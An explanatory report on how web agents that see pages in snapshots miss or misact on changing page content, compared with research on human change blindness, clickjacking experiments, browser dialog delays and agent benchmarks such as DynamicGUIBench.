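# How web agents that see pages in snapshots miss changes that a watching person can notice

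## How an agent samples a web page

A web agent is a program that operates a browser for a person. Given an instruction, such as to order printer ink for less than £30, it opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and scrolls until the order goes through. A language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text, chooses each action. Ordinary software gives the model the page and carries out the actions it chooses. Computer-use agents are a wider class that operate a whole desktop, including the browser, and much of the research on timing concerns them.

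Most web agents see a page in separate snapshots, each a single picture or text copy of the page. The model chooses an action from one snapshot and receives another after the action. The page keeps running in between. A person at the same screen has the page in view the whole time, though they may still miss a change. An agent can miss information because no snapshot captured it, and it can act on a page that has changed since the last snapshot. How often either happens depends on how the agent samples the page and how long the gaps between snapshots are.

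### The loop

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, describe the cycle as observe, reason, act. One step runs like this:

1. The agent's software captures a screenshot.
2. It sends the screenshot to the model with a record of earlier steps, and the model returns an action from a short list: click, type, scroll, wait or done.
3. The browser carries out the action.
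4. The software pauses briefly so that the page can respond, then captures the next screenshot.

Each screenshot records one instant. Li and Shi point out that giving the model several past screenshots does not show it what happened between them, because they were all taken at the same point in earlier cycles, just after an action.

If an agent captures the page every T seconds and a message stays on screen for v seconds, where v is shorter than T, the chance that a capture includes the message is v/T. This assumes the message appears at a moment unrelated to the agent's cycle. A three-second message has a 60% chance of being captured on a five-second cycle and a 30% chance on a ten-second one. The formula does not apply to messages triggered by the agent's own click, because they start at a fixed point in the cycle. For example, a confirmation that appears immediately and lasts two seconds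 will still be visible if the next capture comes half a second after the click. Even when a capture includes a moving element, a single frame does not show the movement.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to letting the company's Claude models run a desktop, allows a model to take several actions between screenshots. Taking a screenshot is itself an action that the model requests. The model can also return a batch of actions, such as clicking a search field, typing a phrase and then taking a screenshot, which the developer's software runs in order. In that batch, the model decides what to type using a screenshot from before the click. Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch when one action fails, but the software registers a click on the wrong button as successful. The guide's sample code pauses for half a second after a click.

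OpenAI's documentation describes a similar pattern, in which the model returns an ordered list of actions and the developer's software runs them, then captures the updated screen. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends having the model write a short script, which may contain loops and conditions, and taking a new screenshot after each small group of actions. Such a script could in principle read the page between actions without another call to the model, which would shorten the loop for any change that the model had foreseen. With Google's Gemini models, the developer sends a request, and the model analyses a screenshot and returns a suggested action. In these interfaces, all three companies leave the developer's software to run the loop, so two products built on the same model may look at a page at different moments.

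### What the model receives, and where a click goes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, sort the snapshots that browser agents use into three kinds:

- Screenshots preserve the layout as a person would see it, but the model has to work out from the pixels where each control is.
- Structured text comes from the DOM (Document Object Model, the browser's live tree of a page's elements, which scripts can change at any time) or from the accessibility tree, the description of the page that screen readers use. It gives roles, labels and states, such as a button labelled "Place order" that the page has disabled.
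- Combined views pair such text with a screenshot from the same moment.

An agent working from the DOM usually does not have a live view of the page, even though the DOM itself is live. The model receives text that the software copied at one moment, and like a picture of the page, that text does not update when the page changes.

Clicks come in two main types. A coordinate click goes to a position on the screen, such as 512 pixels across and 742 down, and lands on whatever is there when it arrives. An element click uses an identifier to reach a page element, even if the element has moved. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supplies a page as lines of text with a short reference for each link or button, so the model can click "ref_2" without first finding the link in a screenshot.

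If a late banner pushes a button down by 80 pixels, an element click still reaches the button, but a coordinate click does not. If the button is gone, an element click normally fails with an error instead of hitting something else. In Playwright, a browser-automation library with tools for agents, an element reference stays valid only until the page changes, and using an outdated one produces an error message with advice to take a new snapshot. Most of these tools also return a new snapshot after every action. None of this helps when the button stays in place but the price beside it changes. This is one reason Jiang and colleagues treat layout changes and value changes as separate problems.

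The kind of snapshot an agent takes does not determine how it clicks. Midscene, one of the ten open-source agents that Jiang and colleagues examined, takes in structured page data but clicks by screen coordinates. Where a click lands depends more on how the agent clicks than on the kind of snapshot it takes.

### Why the page does not wait

A web page is a running program whose processes follow their own schedules. A timer may remove a message after a few seconds, a server may reply with a new stock count, or an advertising network may fill an empty slot and push down everything below it. Jiang and colleagues explain that, to the browser, an agent is another source of input events, like a mouse. Browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides what to do, because human users never needed one and freezing would break the responsiveness that modern sites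 rely on.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes home page. The page finishes its first rendering and shows a normal reading view. Shortly afterwards, an advertisement loads over part of the area the agent has chosen to click, and the click opens the advertiser's site. They remark that people easily notice and avoid such changes, but this is an assumption, since their experiments tested only agents.

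On a page that changes only when the agent acts, an agent that sees snapshots misses almost nothing. Many standard agent tests resemble that case, which helps explain how an agent with poor timing can still score high. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, list seven well-known test sets built from static data, where nothing can change while the model computes. They list nine more that run on live software but take only one observation per action, and in eight of those, acting late does not count against the agent.

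### How long a step takes

The observation-to-action gap is the time between taking a snapshot and the arrival on the page of the action chosen from it. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured a very similar interval. Xu ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an Ubuntu virtual machine on ten tasks from OSWorld, a widely used collection of desktop tasks. The sample covered file management, terminal commands and browser use. The program recorded the time when it captured the screenshot and again when it sent the mouse or keyboard event. The mean gap was 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 and a range from 3.18 to 13.23. On one simple checkout page, the same model had a mean gap of 4.06 seconds over 45 trials, with far less spread. Ten tasks are too few to show much about how often very short or very long gaps occur.

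Other published figures time different stretches of the loop:

- Li and Shi give 3–5 seconds as typical for a whole step, including the model's computation, the action and the pause. In their own tests one model, Grok-4, needed about 80–180 seconds for a single call.
- Jiang and colleagues give 5–15 seconds as typical for the model's reasoning alone.
- Chen and Wang report 5.3 seconds for a response from Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that they ran on a single NVIDIA chip.

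A reasoning time of 5–15 seconds cannot fit inside a 3–5 second step, so the two ranges must describe different models or settings. The figures also don't show a trend, because the newest, 5.3 seconds, comes from one locally run model, and a hosted service could be faster or slower. Anthropic lists latency first among the limitations of computer use and advises developers to choose tasks where speed is not critical, but gives no figure. Its guide now covers several models later than Opus 4.6, and Xu's mean may not apply to them. The figures do support a gap of several seconds per step, which is longer than many changes on a web page take. Four to seven seconds is a fair expectation for the systems measured, though much longer gaps are possible.

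### Four timing failures on one purchase page

The length of the gap does not by itself explain what went wrong in a given case. Chen and Wang therefore mark four events in each step. E is a change on the page that matters to the task. O is the moment when an observation becomes available to the agent's software. D is the moment when the agent's choice becomes final, so that nothing can alter it any more. A is the moment when the application receives the action. The order in which these events fall gives four kinds of failure:

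- Missed: the relevant evidence disappears before any snapshot captures it.
- Stale: newer evidence is available before the choice becomes final, but the action rests on an older observation.
- Invalidated: the action is correct when it becomes final and wrong by the time it arrives.
- Late: the action arrives after the chance to act has closed.

A made-up purchase can illustrate all four. A shopper asks an agent to buy a certain kettle, use any discount on offer and pick the earliest delivery. The model replies four seconds after each snapshot, close to Xu's checkout figure, and the agent's software pauses for half a second after each action.

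| Second | On the page | In the agent's software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Kettle at £38, with an "Add to basket" button | Captures the first snapshot |
| 1.0 | A message offers a code worth £5 off | Model computing |
| 3.5 | The message disappears | Model computing |
| 4.0 | The basket opens | Clicks "Add to basket" |
| 4.5 | Earliest delivery is Thursday | Captures the second snapshot |
| 6.0 | A Wednesday slot appears | Model computing |
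| 6.5 | Wednesday still available | Saves an extra screenshot to its log but does not send it to the model |
| 8.5 | The payment form opens | Clicks Thursday |
| 9.0 | An empty postcode field above "Place order" | Captures the third snapshot |
| 13.0 | No change yet | Receives two actions: type the postcode, then click at the button's coordinates |
| 13.5 | A delivery notice loads and pushes the button down | Typing |
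| 14.0 | The click lands on the notice | Clicks the button's old position |
| 14.5 | A countdown shows that the basket expires in three seconds | Captures the fourth snapshot |
| 17.5 | The basket expires | Model computing |
| 18.5 | The order fails | Clicks "Place order" |

The discount code is a missed event. It was on screen for two and a half seconds, between two snapshots that accurately showed the page without it. The shopper pays £5 more as a result, and nothing in the agent's record would show that anything had gone wrong.

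The Thursday delivery is a stale choice. The software had a picture of the Wednesday slot two seconds before the model replied, but did not use it in the pending decision. A stale choice requires an observation newer than the one the model is using, and the plain loop has none because it captures nothing while the model computes. If an engineer adds captures between steps but does not let them influence the pending action, a missed event becomes a stale choice and the agent still makes the same purchase.

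The click on the delivery notice is an invalidated action. Its coordinates were right when the choice became final at 13.0 seconds, but became wrong while the software was typing. In a plain loop, an action reaches the page shortly after the choice is final. A batch lengthens this delay for every action after the first, and a pause for human approval also lengthens it. One of OpenAI's sample programs checks again just before clicking that the target is still under the chosen point. A comment in the code explains that the page may have changed after approval.

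The last click was late because the model took four seconds to respond to a three-second deadline, even though the snapshot at 14.5 seconds had shown it the countdown. Chen and Wang produced this failure in an experiment with Qwen3.8-27B. The model had to click a notification that lasted four seconds, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond. It picked the correct target and succeeded in every trial in which the chance to click stayed open, and failed in every trial in which the notification expired on schedule.

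A missed event and an invalidated action can differ only in when the page changed. Chen and Wang describe two runs in which the click reached the application exactly 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed because a notification had vanished. In one run, the notification vanished after the choice became final, and they count the action as invalidated. In the other, it vanished before that point, but the latest observation still showed it, and they count this as missed evidence. By that rule, a banner that appears during the model's long computation and isn't recorded is also a missed event, even though an onlooker would say that the agent clicked on a page that had changed. Since the computation takes up most of the time between observation and click, a large share of misdirected clicks in a plain loop would count as missed events.

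For most purposes, a coarser division into two groups is more useful. In the first group, the information never enters any snapshot, as with the discount code. Even a highly capable model cannot use information it never received, so the only remedy is to take snapshots more often or at better moments. In the second group, the information was in a snapshot and true at the time but no longer holds when the action lands, as with the position of the "Place order" button or the basket that had not yet expired. Taking more snapshots does not fix this by itself. Either the action has to land sooner, or something has to check it against the current page before it is sent. The unrecorded banner belongs to both groups, because no snapshot captured it and the button's position in the snapshot is no longer correct.

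## How people notice change on a screen, and when they fail to

Jiang and colleagues say that people easily notice and avoid changes such as an advertisement that appears late, but they cite no study to support this. Psychologists have studied for decades how people detect visual changes, and security researchers have measured how often people click on something that has just moved under the pointer. The results support the claim for some changes and contradict it for others. Much depends on where the person's attention is and how long before the click the change happens.

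### Why a sudden change draws attention

When something on a screen appears, vanishes or jumps, the light reaching one part of the eye changes abruptly. The visual system responds with a brief signal, as it does to movement, that draws attention to that spot, so the viewer can notice the change without remembering how the page looked before.

Yantis and Jonides (1984), in *Abrupt visual onsets and selective attention*, studied this effect by asking people to search for a target letter among others. One letter appeared suddenly, while the rest emerged from figures already on the screen when some of their lines disappeared. Such a search normally takes longer when there are more letters. According to the psychologist Miller's summary, the number of letters made no difference to the search time when the target was the one that appeared suddenly, because attention went to it first.

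Franconeri, Simons and Junge (2004) tried to remove any incentive to look out for new things from a search task, and still found that some dynamic events captured attention. Their result addresses the objection that people searching a display may deliberately look for anything new, in which case a sudden appearance does not capture their attention by itself. Todd and Kramer, in *Attentional misguidance in visual search*, describe earlier research in which an irrelevant object with a unique colour or brightness apparently did not capture attention, but one that appeared suddenly did. On a web page, a banner that pops up would therefore be more likely to capture attention than a warning that has been red since the page loaded.

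### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change when the motion signal is hidden or absent. The best-known demonstration is the flicker experiment in Rensink, O'Regan and Clark's *To See or Not to See* (1997). They took 48 colour photographs of real scenes and made an altered copy of each, in which one object had changed colour, moved, appeared or disappeared. The screen alternated between the original and the copy, showing each twice in a row for 240 milliseconds at a time, with a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds after every showing. Ten people watched each sequence for up to a minute, pressed a key when they saw the change, and described it.

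The researchers also sorted the changes by how interesting the altered object was. Five other people had described each scene briefly. An object that at least three of them mentioned counted as central, and one that nobody mentioned counted as marginal. The average times to find a change were:

| Condition | Time to find the change |
|---|---|
| Blanks between pictures, marginal object | 10.9 seconds |
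| Blanks between pictures, central object | 4.7 seconds |
| No blanks | 0.9 seconds |

The changes were large. In one picture, a railing behind two people shifted by about three degrees of visual angle, roughly a ninth of the picture's width, and viewers took an average of 10.4 seconds to find it. A few changes took more than 50 seconds. The marginal changes were more than 20% larger in area than the central ones, so size does not explain why people were slower to find them.

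Two further experiments tested other explanations. The first tested whether 240 milliseconds was too short to commit a picture to memory. People did not become significantly faster when they saw each picture for 560 milliseconds without interruption. The second tested whether the flicker made objects hard to see. People were much faster when a word shown beforehand named the changed object, so they could see it well enough once they knew where to look. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only in something they are attending to, and that new input overwrites whatever they are not attending to. Normally the motion signal from a change directs attention to it. The blanks produce motion signals all over the screen at once, so the viewer has to search the picture item by item.

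Eye movements can hide a change, as a blank screen can. Rensink and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people missed changes made while their eyes were jumping from one point to another, because the image blurs during the jump. Glancing at another window should have a similar effect, as should a page going white while it reloads. People therefore do not take in all of a page continuously, even when it stays in front of them.

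An agent's snapshots resemble the flicker display in one respect: nothing in the second picture marks what has changed since the first. The resemblance is limited in other ways:

- The people in the experiment saw both versions over and over. An agent may never receive the version that matters, like the discount code that came and went between two snapshots.
- People lose the unattended parts of the earlier picture. An agent's software can keep the earlier snapshot in full and compare it with the new one, pixel by pixel or line by line. It would find the moved railing at once, though it would also flag every rotating advertisement.
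- For a person, the blank is an unusual condition, and without it they found the same changes in under a second. For an agent that works from separate snapshots, the gap is always there and lasts for seconds, not 80 milliseconds.

The experiment therefore shows how much people depend on the motion signal, but not how well a model would detect changes between two screenshots placed side by side.

Slow changes can also be hard to notice. If a price fades into another over ten seconds, or a panel creeps down the page, there is little motion signal at any moment. If Rensink and colleagues are right, people should miss many such changes even with the page in full view, though their experiment did not test this because every change in it was a sudden swap. Snapshots could work better than continuous viewing here, because two captures taken ten seconds apart contain the whole difference.

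### When attention is somewhere else

People can also fail to see an object in plain view because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Rensink and colleagues give the example of a driver whose mind wanders and who misses a road sign. In the laboratory studies they discuss, people who gave their full attention to certain objects or events did not see irrelevant ones. The effect depended on surprise, since people who suspected that the other objects might matter gave them a little attention, and that was enough to see them.

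That small amount of attention does little to help people notice changes. In the flicker experiment, people knew that something would change but still took many seconds to find it. A shopper who expects pop-ups will probably see one, but may not see that a delivery date further down has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. Someone told to watch the date has a better chance of noticing, as did the viewers who received a word beforehand.

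In *Hacking in the Blind* (2016), a study of attacks on the screens of safety-critical equipment, researchers altered values that people had entered in an online task and counted how often the alteration succeeded. They made some alterations while the person was still working on the field or slider, and others as the person confirmed the entry.

| What changed | While the person was working on it | As the person confirmed |
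|---|---|---|
| Text | 37–50% succeeded | 93–96% succeeded |
| Slider position | 6–12% succeeded | 90–95% succeeded |

The ranges reflect different speeds of attack. A slider that moves by itself is hard to miss, but a large minority of people missed changes to text even while they were working on it. Almost everyone missed both kinds of change at the moment of confirmation, and changes lasting 250 milliseconds did not succeed significantly less often than faster ones. The researchers suggest that changes made before confirmation failed more often because they stayed visible for longer, so the confirmation figures measure the shortage of time as much as change blindness. Only two participants commented on the changing values, and both blamed a software glitch.

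### The last few hundred milliseconds before a click

People, like agents, act on a page as it was a moment earlier. In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) studied how attackers can exploit this to trick people into clicking something they did not intend to. They put the time people need to react to a visual change at a few hundred milliseconds. If a page swaps one button for another within that time, a person's click lands on the new button even if they are looking straight at it.

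They call this a bait-and-switch attack. They compare it to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which something changes after a program checks it but the program uses it as if it hadn't, except that here the person does the checking.

Noticing the swap may not be enough to stop the click. *Clickjacking Revisited* (Akhawe, He and colleagues, 2014) explains this with a model from psychology in which a command to act races against a command to stop. To use invented numbers, suppose a person notices the wrong button 150 milliseconds after a cue and needs another 250 to stop. The stop would take effect at 400 milliseconds, too late to prevent a click at 350. In this model, the person clicks anyway whenever the time to notice the problem plus the time to stop exceeds the time to click. Fast, practised clicking and delayed noticing therefore both make the error more likely.

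Huang and colleagues ran their experiments in February 2012 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 3,521 participants at 25 cents each and assigned them at random to 27 groups. After excluding repeat participants, and people in some groups whose Facebook login they could not confirm, they analysed 2,064. Of the participants, 84% were under 35.

The cleanest test of timing used a double-click. The page asked people to double-click a decoy button. After the first click, a window opened under the pointer with a button that would give the attacker access to the person's Google account, and the second click fell on it. The researchers tested the attack without protection and with three defences:

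| Protection | People tricked |
|---|---|
| None | 43 of 90 (47%) |
| Button ignores clicks for its first 250 milliseconds on screen | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| Button ignores clicks for its first 500 milliseconds on screen | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| Pointer must leave the window and come back | 0 of 88 |

The 47% probably understates the danger, because 31 of the 46 people who escaped by not clicking in time had a window that took more than half a second to open, likely longer than their double-click. The shorter delay was the most common interval between the two clicks in a 1984 mouse experiment, and the longer one was the default limit for a double-click in Windows. The differences between the three defences were not statistically significant. The researchers preferred the one based on pointer movement because it does not make people wait and an attacker cannot get round it by persuading someone to hold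 the mouse still for five seconds.

Another experiment used a game with a $100 prize, in which people clicked buttons around the screen as fast as they could. When the researchers placed a Facebook "Like" button over a game button just before the expected click, 80 of 84 people (95%) clicked it. But in a comparison group, where the "Like" button appeared as the next target with no switch, 83 of 84 clicked it. Players had learned to click anything, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about reaction time, and the double-click result is better evidence.

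A harder version of the game added a fake cursor, and 92% of people clicked the "Like" button the first time their pointer reached it. The researchers combined several defences against it:

- They delayed the button's response when it appeared.
- They required the pointer to leave the button and return.
- They froze the rest of the screen when the pointer came within 20 pixels.

Together these brought the rate down to 16%. Ignoring clicks for half a second after the pointer entered the button brought it down to 4%, and ignoring them for a full second brought it down to 1%. In their browser prototype, InContext, websites mark their sensitive buttons. Before accepting a click on one, the browser checks that the person could see the whole button and that it had been still for long enough. The check added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click.

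### Why browsers delay the buttons of security dialogs

Browser makers had encountered the problem years earlier. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes a page that asks visitors to type "only" to prove they are human. When they type the "n", the page tries to install software, so the browser opens a dialog with "Yes" and "No" buttons. The "y" at the end of the word presses "Yes". The attack worked on Mozilla, Internet Explorer and Opera.

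In an earlier report to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, Ruderman had listed several possible fixes, "all of which suck". One was to wait a second after the dialog becomes the active window before enabling its install button. Firefox adopted a delay of this kind, which gives people time to see that a dialog has opened and to stop typing or clicking. Users complained about the wait, and participants on Mozilla's bug tracker debated whether two seconds was too long, with one calculating that someone would have to install 30 add-ons to lose a minute.

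Delays are easy to get wrong. Mozilla's *File action dialog tampering* (2008) describes an attack in which a page brought a dialog back to the front just before the person clicked at a predictable time and place. Mozilla's *Delay following click events in file download dialog too short* (2016) reported that the delay on Apple's desktop system was short enough for the second click of a double-click to reach the dialog. According to Akhawe and colleagues, Firefox was the only browser that used such delays consistently in 2014, and others probably didn't because delays inconvenience users. Google's Chrome required two clicks instead.

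Keeping a new dialog's button disabled for one second gives a person, who reacts in a few hundred milliseconds, enough time to notice the dialog. An agent that clicks four to seven seconds after its last snapshot may click once the button is already enabled, even though no snapshot has shown the dialog.

A delay does not always protect people either. Akhawe and colleagues designed five games in which the "Like" button stayed fully visible for at least a second before the click, and tested them on 568 people. In one game, players watched falling blocks in the top right corner of the screen while clicking in the bottom left, where the "Like" button replaced the clicking area, and 55% clicked it. Another game trained players to click, move and click in a fixed sequence, so that the second click was already under way when they noticed the button, and 20% clicked it. The most successful game briefly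 replaced the pointer with a false one that moved in the wrong direction, and 99% of players clicked the button.

These percentages exclude people who admitted in a survey that they had clicked knowingly. Some deliberate clicks may remain, because Huang and colleagues had used the same questions and found, by checking the answers against their logs, that many people answered inaccurately. Even so, the results would be hard to explain if a second of visibility were enough for everyone to notice the button.

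### Are such changes easy to notice and avoid?

The Forbes advertisement that Jiang and colleagues remarked on is close to the easiest kind of change for a person to notice. It is large, appears suddenly, and covers the place where the person is about to click, so it should draw attention at once. Most people should see it and hold back if it loads two seconds before the click, but many will click on it if it loads only 200 milliseconds before. This is a judgement from the mechanism and from related tasks, because none of these experiments put people and agents on the same changing page.

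An agent working from snapshots is still much more exposed to late changes than a person watching the page. If an advertisement is equally likely to load at any moment in the five seconds before a click, and a person needs 300 milliseconds to notice it and stop, it would come too late for the person in 6% of cases, plus any in which they overlook it. An agent using a snapshot taken five seconds before the click would miss it every time. An attacker who can predict the click can remove much of the person's advantage by timing the change, as the double-click attack did. The high rates in the clickjacking studies come from pages built to deceive, so they do not show how often people misclick on ordinary sites. The same is true of *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020), which reports that 72% of participants on desktop browsers and 95% on mobile ones were tricked into granting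 permissions when the browser had no prevention mechanism. Clickjacking also includes hidden and disguised buttons, so those figures do not isolate the effect of timing.

The claim that a watching person can notice changes is weakest for changes to a value. A changed digit in a price is small and may be far from the button the person is looking at, and a page refresh can completely hide the motion signal. In *Hacking in the Blind*, more than a third of text alterations succeeded while people were working on the field that changed. A shopper who checked the total ten seconds before reaching for "Place order" has had enough time to react to a new price but may never have noticed it.

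## Messages, animation and motion that fall between snapshots

Unlike a changed total, a message that appears and disappears between two snapshots won't be there when the agent looks again. Such a message is a transient event, meaning something on screen that comes and goes without any action by the user. Pop-up confirmations, rotating offers and brief error notices are common examples.

### The chance of catching a brief event

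If a message appears at a random time, the chance that a snapshot captures it is the message's time on screen divided by the time between snapshots, up to a maximum of 100%. With a snapshot every five seconds, a two-second message has a 40% chance of being captured, and a message that lasts five seconds or more is certain to be captured.

An agent can read a message only if it takes a snapshot while the message is legible. With a snapshot every five seconds, it has a 40% chance of catching a two-second message, but only 20% if the message spends half a second fading in and half a second fading out. Repetition raises the chance. If a message is shown three separate times and is fully legible for two seconds each time, the agent misses all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, so it has a 78% chance of catching at least one.

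When the intervals between snapshots are uneven, an agent can miss more short messages than its average interval would suggest. Suppose half of an agent's intervals last 3 seconds and half last 13, roughly the extremes that Xu measured for the observation-to-action gap. If every interval lasted the average 8 seconds, the agent would have a 63% chance of catching a five-second message. With the uneven intervals, the chance is 50%, because a message is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one.

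Many home pages have a rotating carousel, a panel that shows one offer after another in a repeating cycle. With five slides of equal length, one snapshot has a 20% chance of containing any particular slide. Three snapshots at unrelated moments raise that to 49%. Snapshots at regular intervals can keep missing the same slides. If a carousel has four slides of five seconds each and the agent looks every ten seconds, it sees only the first and third slides, however long it stays. Variation in the model's response time usually breaks this pattern.

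An agent that reads text from the DOM may do better with carousels. Many carousels keep all their slides in the DOM and hide all but one, so a text snapshot can contain offers that are not on screen. However, it will not contain a message that the page has already deleted.

### What a single frame leaves out

Some information is missing from a snapshot even when the moving element is in it:

- Direction: a half-open panel looks the same whether it is opening or closing.
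- Speed: measuring it takes two frames and the time between them. Even then, a four-slide carousel that seems to have moved on by one slide may have moved on by five.
- Blinking: a warning that is on for half a second and off for half a second looks steady in half of all frames and is absent from the rest.
- Whether a clock is running: "04:59" looks the same on a live countdown, a stopped one and a picture of one.

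A second snapshot settles some of these points. If the countdown reads 04:52 seven seconds later, it is running, but the deadline may still be fake. A shop can start the same ten-minute countdown for every visitor and keep selling at the same price after it ends. Reloading the page exposes the simplest fake countdowns, because they start again. A site that remembers the visitor can continue the countdown across reloads and still give the next visitor a fresh ten minutes.

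In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, designs that push shoppers towards choices they might not otherwise make, and found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites. To check for deception in patterns with changing values, such as countdown timers, their software returned every four hours for five days, about 30 visits in all. They then applied rules for each type of pattern to the collected data. Data from repeated visits can show that an offer is still available after its deadline or that a timer has restarted.

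A program can find out whether a countdown offer really ends by taking snapshots of the page on several days. A person who watches a false countdown for a full minute can't tell, because the timer runs correctly during that time. However, an agent told to buy something today can rarely wait several days to check.

### A benchmark of events between screenshots

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, an extension of OSWorld with 149 desktop tasks built around information that a screenshot taken after each action may not contain. The tasks cover ten application groups. Chrome accounts for 38 tasks, and 33 involve several programs. The rest use office software, email, an image editor, a media player, a code editor and the operating system. The web tasks run on stored copies of pages so that every agent encounters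 the same events.

The tasks fall into four kinds:

- Interruptions, such as a security prompt or a failed login, that the agent has to deal with before continuing.
- Short-lived references, where the task depends on a recent selection or setting that is no longer visible.
- Changing lists, such as an inbox, where the agent must choose by recency or price because positions shift.
- Content triggers, where the cue to act is in a video, subtitle or passage of text and may be brief.

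In one example, a page briefly shows a cache error with an instruction to click "Refresh". The ordinary agents miss this message and keep clicking "Login".

Ordinary agents completed between 2.8% and 15.1% of the tasks when allowed 50 steps. OpenAI's o3 scored 8.7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with freely available weights, scored highest. These low scores are not all due to timing, since Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 25.8% of the ordinary OSWorld tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the leading agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of those tasks. DynamicGUIBench therefore shows that weak agents do badly on such tasks, but not how much events between screenshots lower a strong agent's score.

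Liu and colleagues also built an agent, DynamicUI, that records the screen throughout a task. It chooses frames for the model as follows:

1. Software sorts the recorded frames into three groups of similar pictures, which removes near-duplicates.
2. A model writes a caption for the central frame of each group.
3. Another model rates each of these frames for relevance to the instruction, from 0 to 3, and gives its confidence in the rating, from 0 to 100.
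4. If the best relevance is below 3 or the best confidence is below 80, the software doubles the number of groups and tries again.
5. The agent receives the frames that pass, about three on average.

DynamicUI has two other parts. The refinement part compares what the agent meant to do with what its action did and corrects the record. The reflection part uses a separate model to review progress and suggest what to do next.

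With Qwen3-VL-8B choosing the actions, the complete system scored 22.1%. Liu and colleagues compared it with versions that received one or three evenly spaced frames from the recording:

| Kind of task | Qwen3-VL-8B alone | One even frame | Three even frames | DynamicUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Short-lived references | 12.3% | 15.3% | 17.0% | 20.0% |
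| Changing lists | 13.6% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Content triggers | 19.2% | 3.9% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| All tasks | 15.1% | 16.8% | 16.4% | 22.1% |

Three frames did no better overall than one, and Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing informative frames matters more than adding frames. The evidence for this is thin. The percentages imply only about 16 interruption tasks, 22 list tasks and 26 content tasks, so one task changes the interruption score by six points. The paper's text also reports a score of 20.8% for the complete system, which would mean 31 completed tasks, but the tables imply 33.

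Most of DynamicUI's gain came from reflection and refinement. Frame selection alone raised the score from 15.1% to 17.4%, hardly more than the single evenly spaced frame did. Adding reflection raised it to 20.8%, and refinement brought it to 22.1%. Reflection used GPT-5.4-mini, a different model from the one choosing the actions. When Qwen3-VL-8B did both jobs, the score fell to 11.3%, below that of Qwen3-VL-8B with no additions. On content triggers, the kind of task closest to a brief message in a video, DynamicUI scored lower than the plain agent.

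### Deciding how long to watch

DynamicUI records everything and selects frames afterwards. In *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead let the model decide when to record. They built a browser copy of a short-video app and wrote 499 tasks for it, using 1,528 videos. The model could take a screenshot, record a clip of a chosen length and frame rate, or wait while the video played. Some tasks required only liking or skipping a video. Others required comparing events across clips, or finding a video that broke a rule and reporting it.

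People completed 94.0% of the tasks while watching 9.7% of the total running time. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 69.3% and watched 11.9%. It scored 90.4% on basic actions, but 60.2% on questions that needed evidence from several sources and 57.4% on tasks that combined watching with acting. The people tested were annotators who had all co-written the paper, so 94.0% may be higher than most users would achieve.

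People skimmed 52% of the videos, watching no more than a tenth of each, and then watched the promising ones for longer. None of the four strongest models skimmed more than 26%. An annotator checked 100 runs by each of these models and found that in 39–61% of runs the model had watched too little of a video that mattered, and in 25–43% it had spent a long time on one that was irrelevant or that it had already understood.

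Yao and colleagues then tried to correct this with instructions, using one model, Seed-1.8, that normally completed 65.6% of the tasks. Its completion rate fell to 57.1% when they told it to watch more, which it did, and to 56.3% when they told it to watch less. Even an instruction describing the human habit of glancing first lowered the rate, to 59.4%. A model that can record clips may still record the wrong ones, and simple instructions did not fix that here.

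Missing something mattered less in this test than it might on a shopping page, because the agent could scroll back or drag the progress bar to replay a scene. A pop-up message usually can't be replayed.

### Whether more frames are enough

The model can read a text message from one legible frame, so the agent only has to take snapshots often enough to capture the message and pass the right one to the model. Motion is harder because the model also has to compare frames.

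*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tests an extreme case with SpookyBench, a benchmark of 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white dots. In the videos that hide words, the dots inside the letters drift one way and the dots outside drift the other way, so the letters appear only when the video plays. Six people identified about 98% of the hidden words, objects and scenes, while every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

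Three people also watched a sample of 120 videos at reduced frame rates:

| Frames per second | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% |
| 5 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 59.4% |
| 20 | 95.0% |
| 30 | 95.6% |

People saw nothing at one frame per second either, and an agent that takes a snapshot every five seconds gets only a fifth as many frames. Much of the human advantage in seeing motion therefore depends on having enough frames. But more frames did not help the four models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested across the same range, which stayed at 0% even at 30 frames per second.

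The models could use the motion once software had turned it into a picture. When the researchers computed where the movement changed and drew those boundaries onto the frames, GPT-4o rose from 0% to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B to 51.5%. They found the boundaries with an old method that needs no language model. Drawing the boundaries barely helped with videos of moving scenes, where both models stayed below 4%. Two models trained on 400 of the videos still scored 0%.

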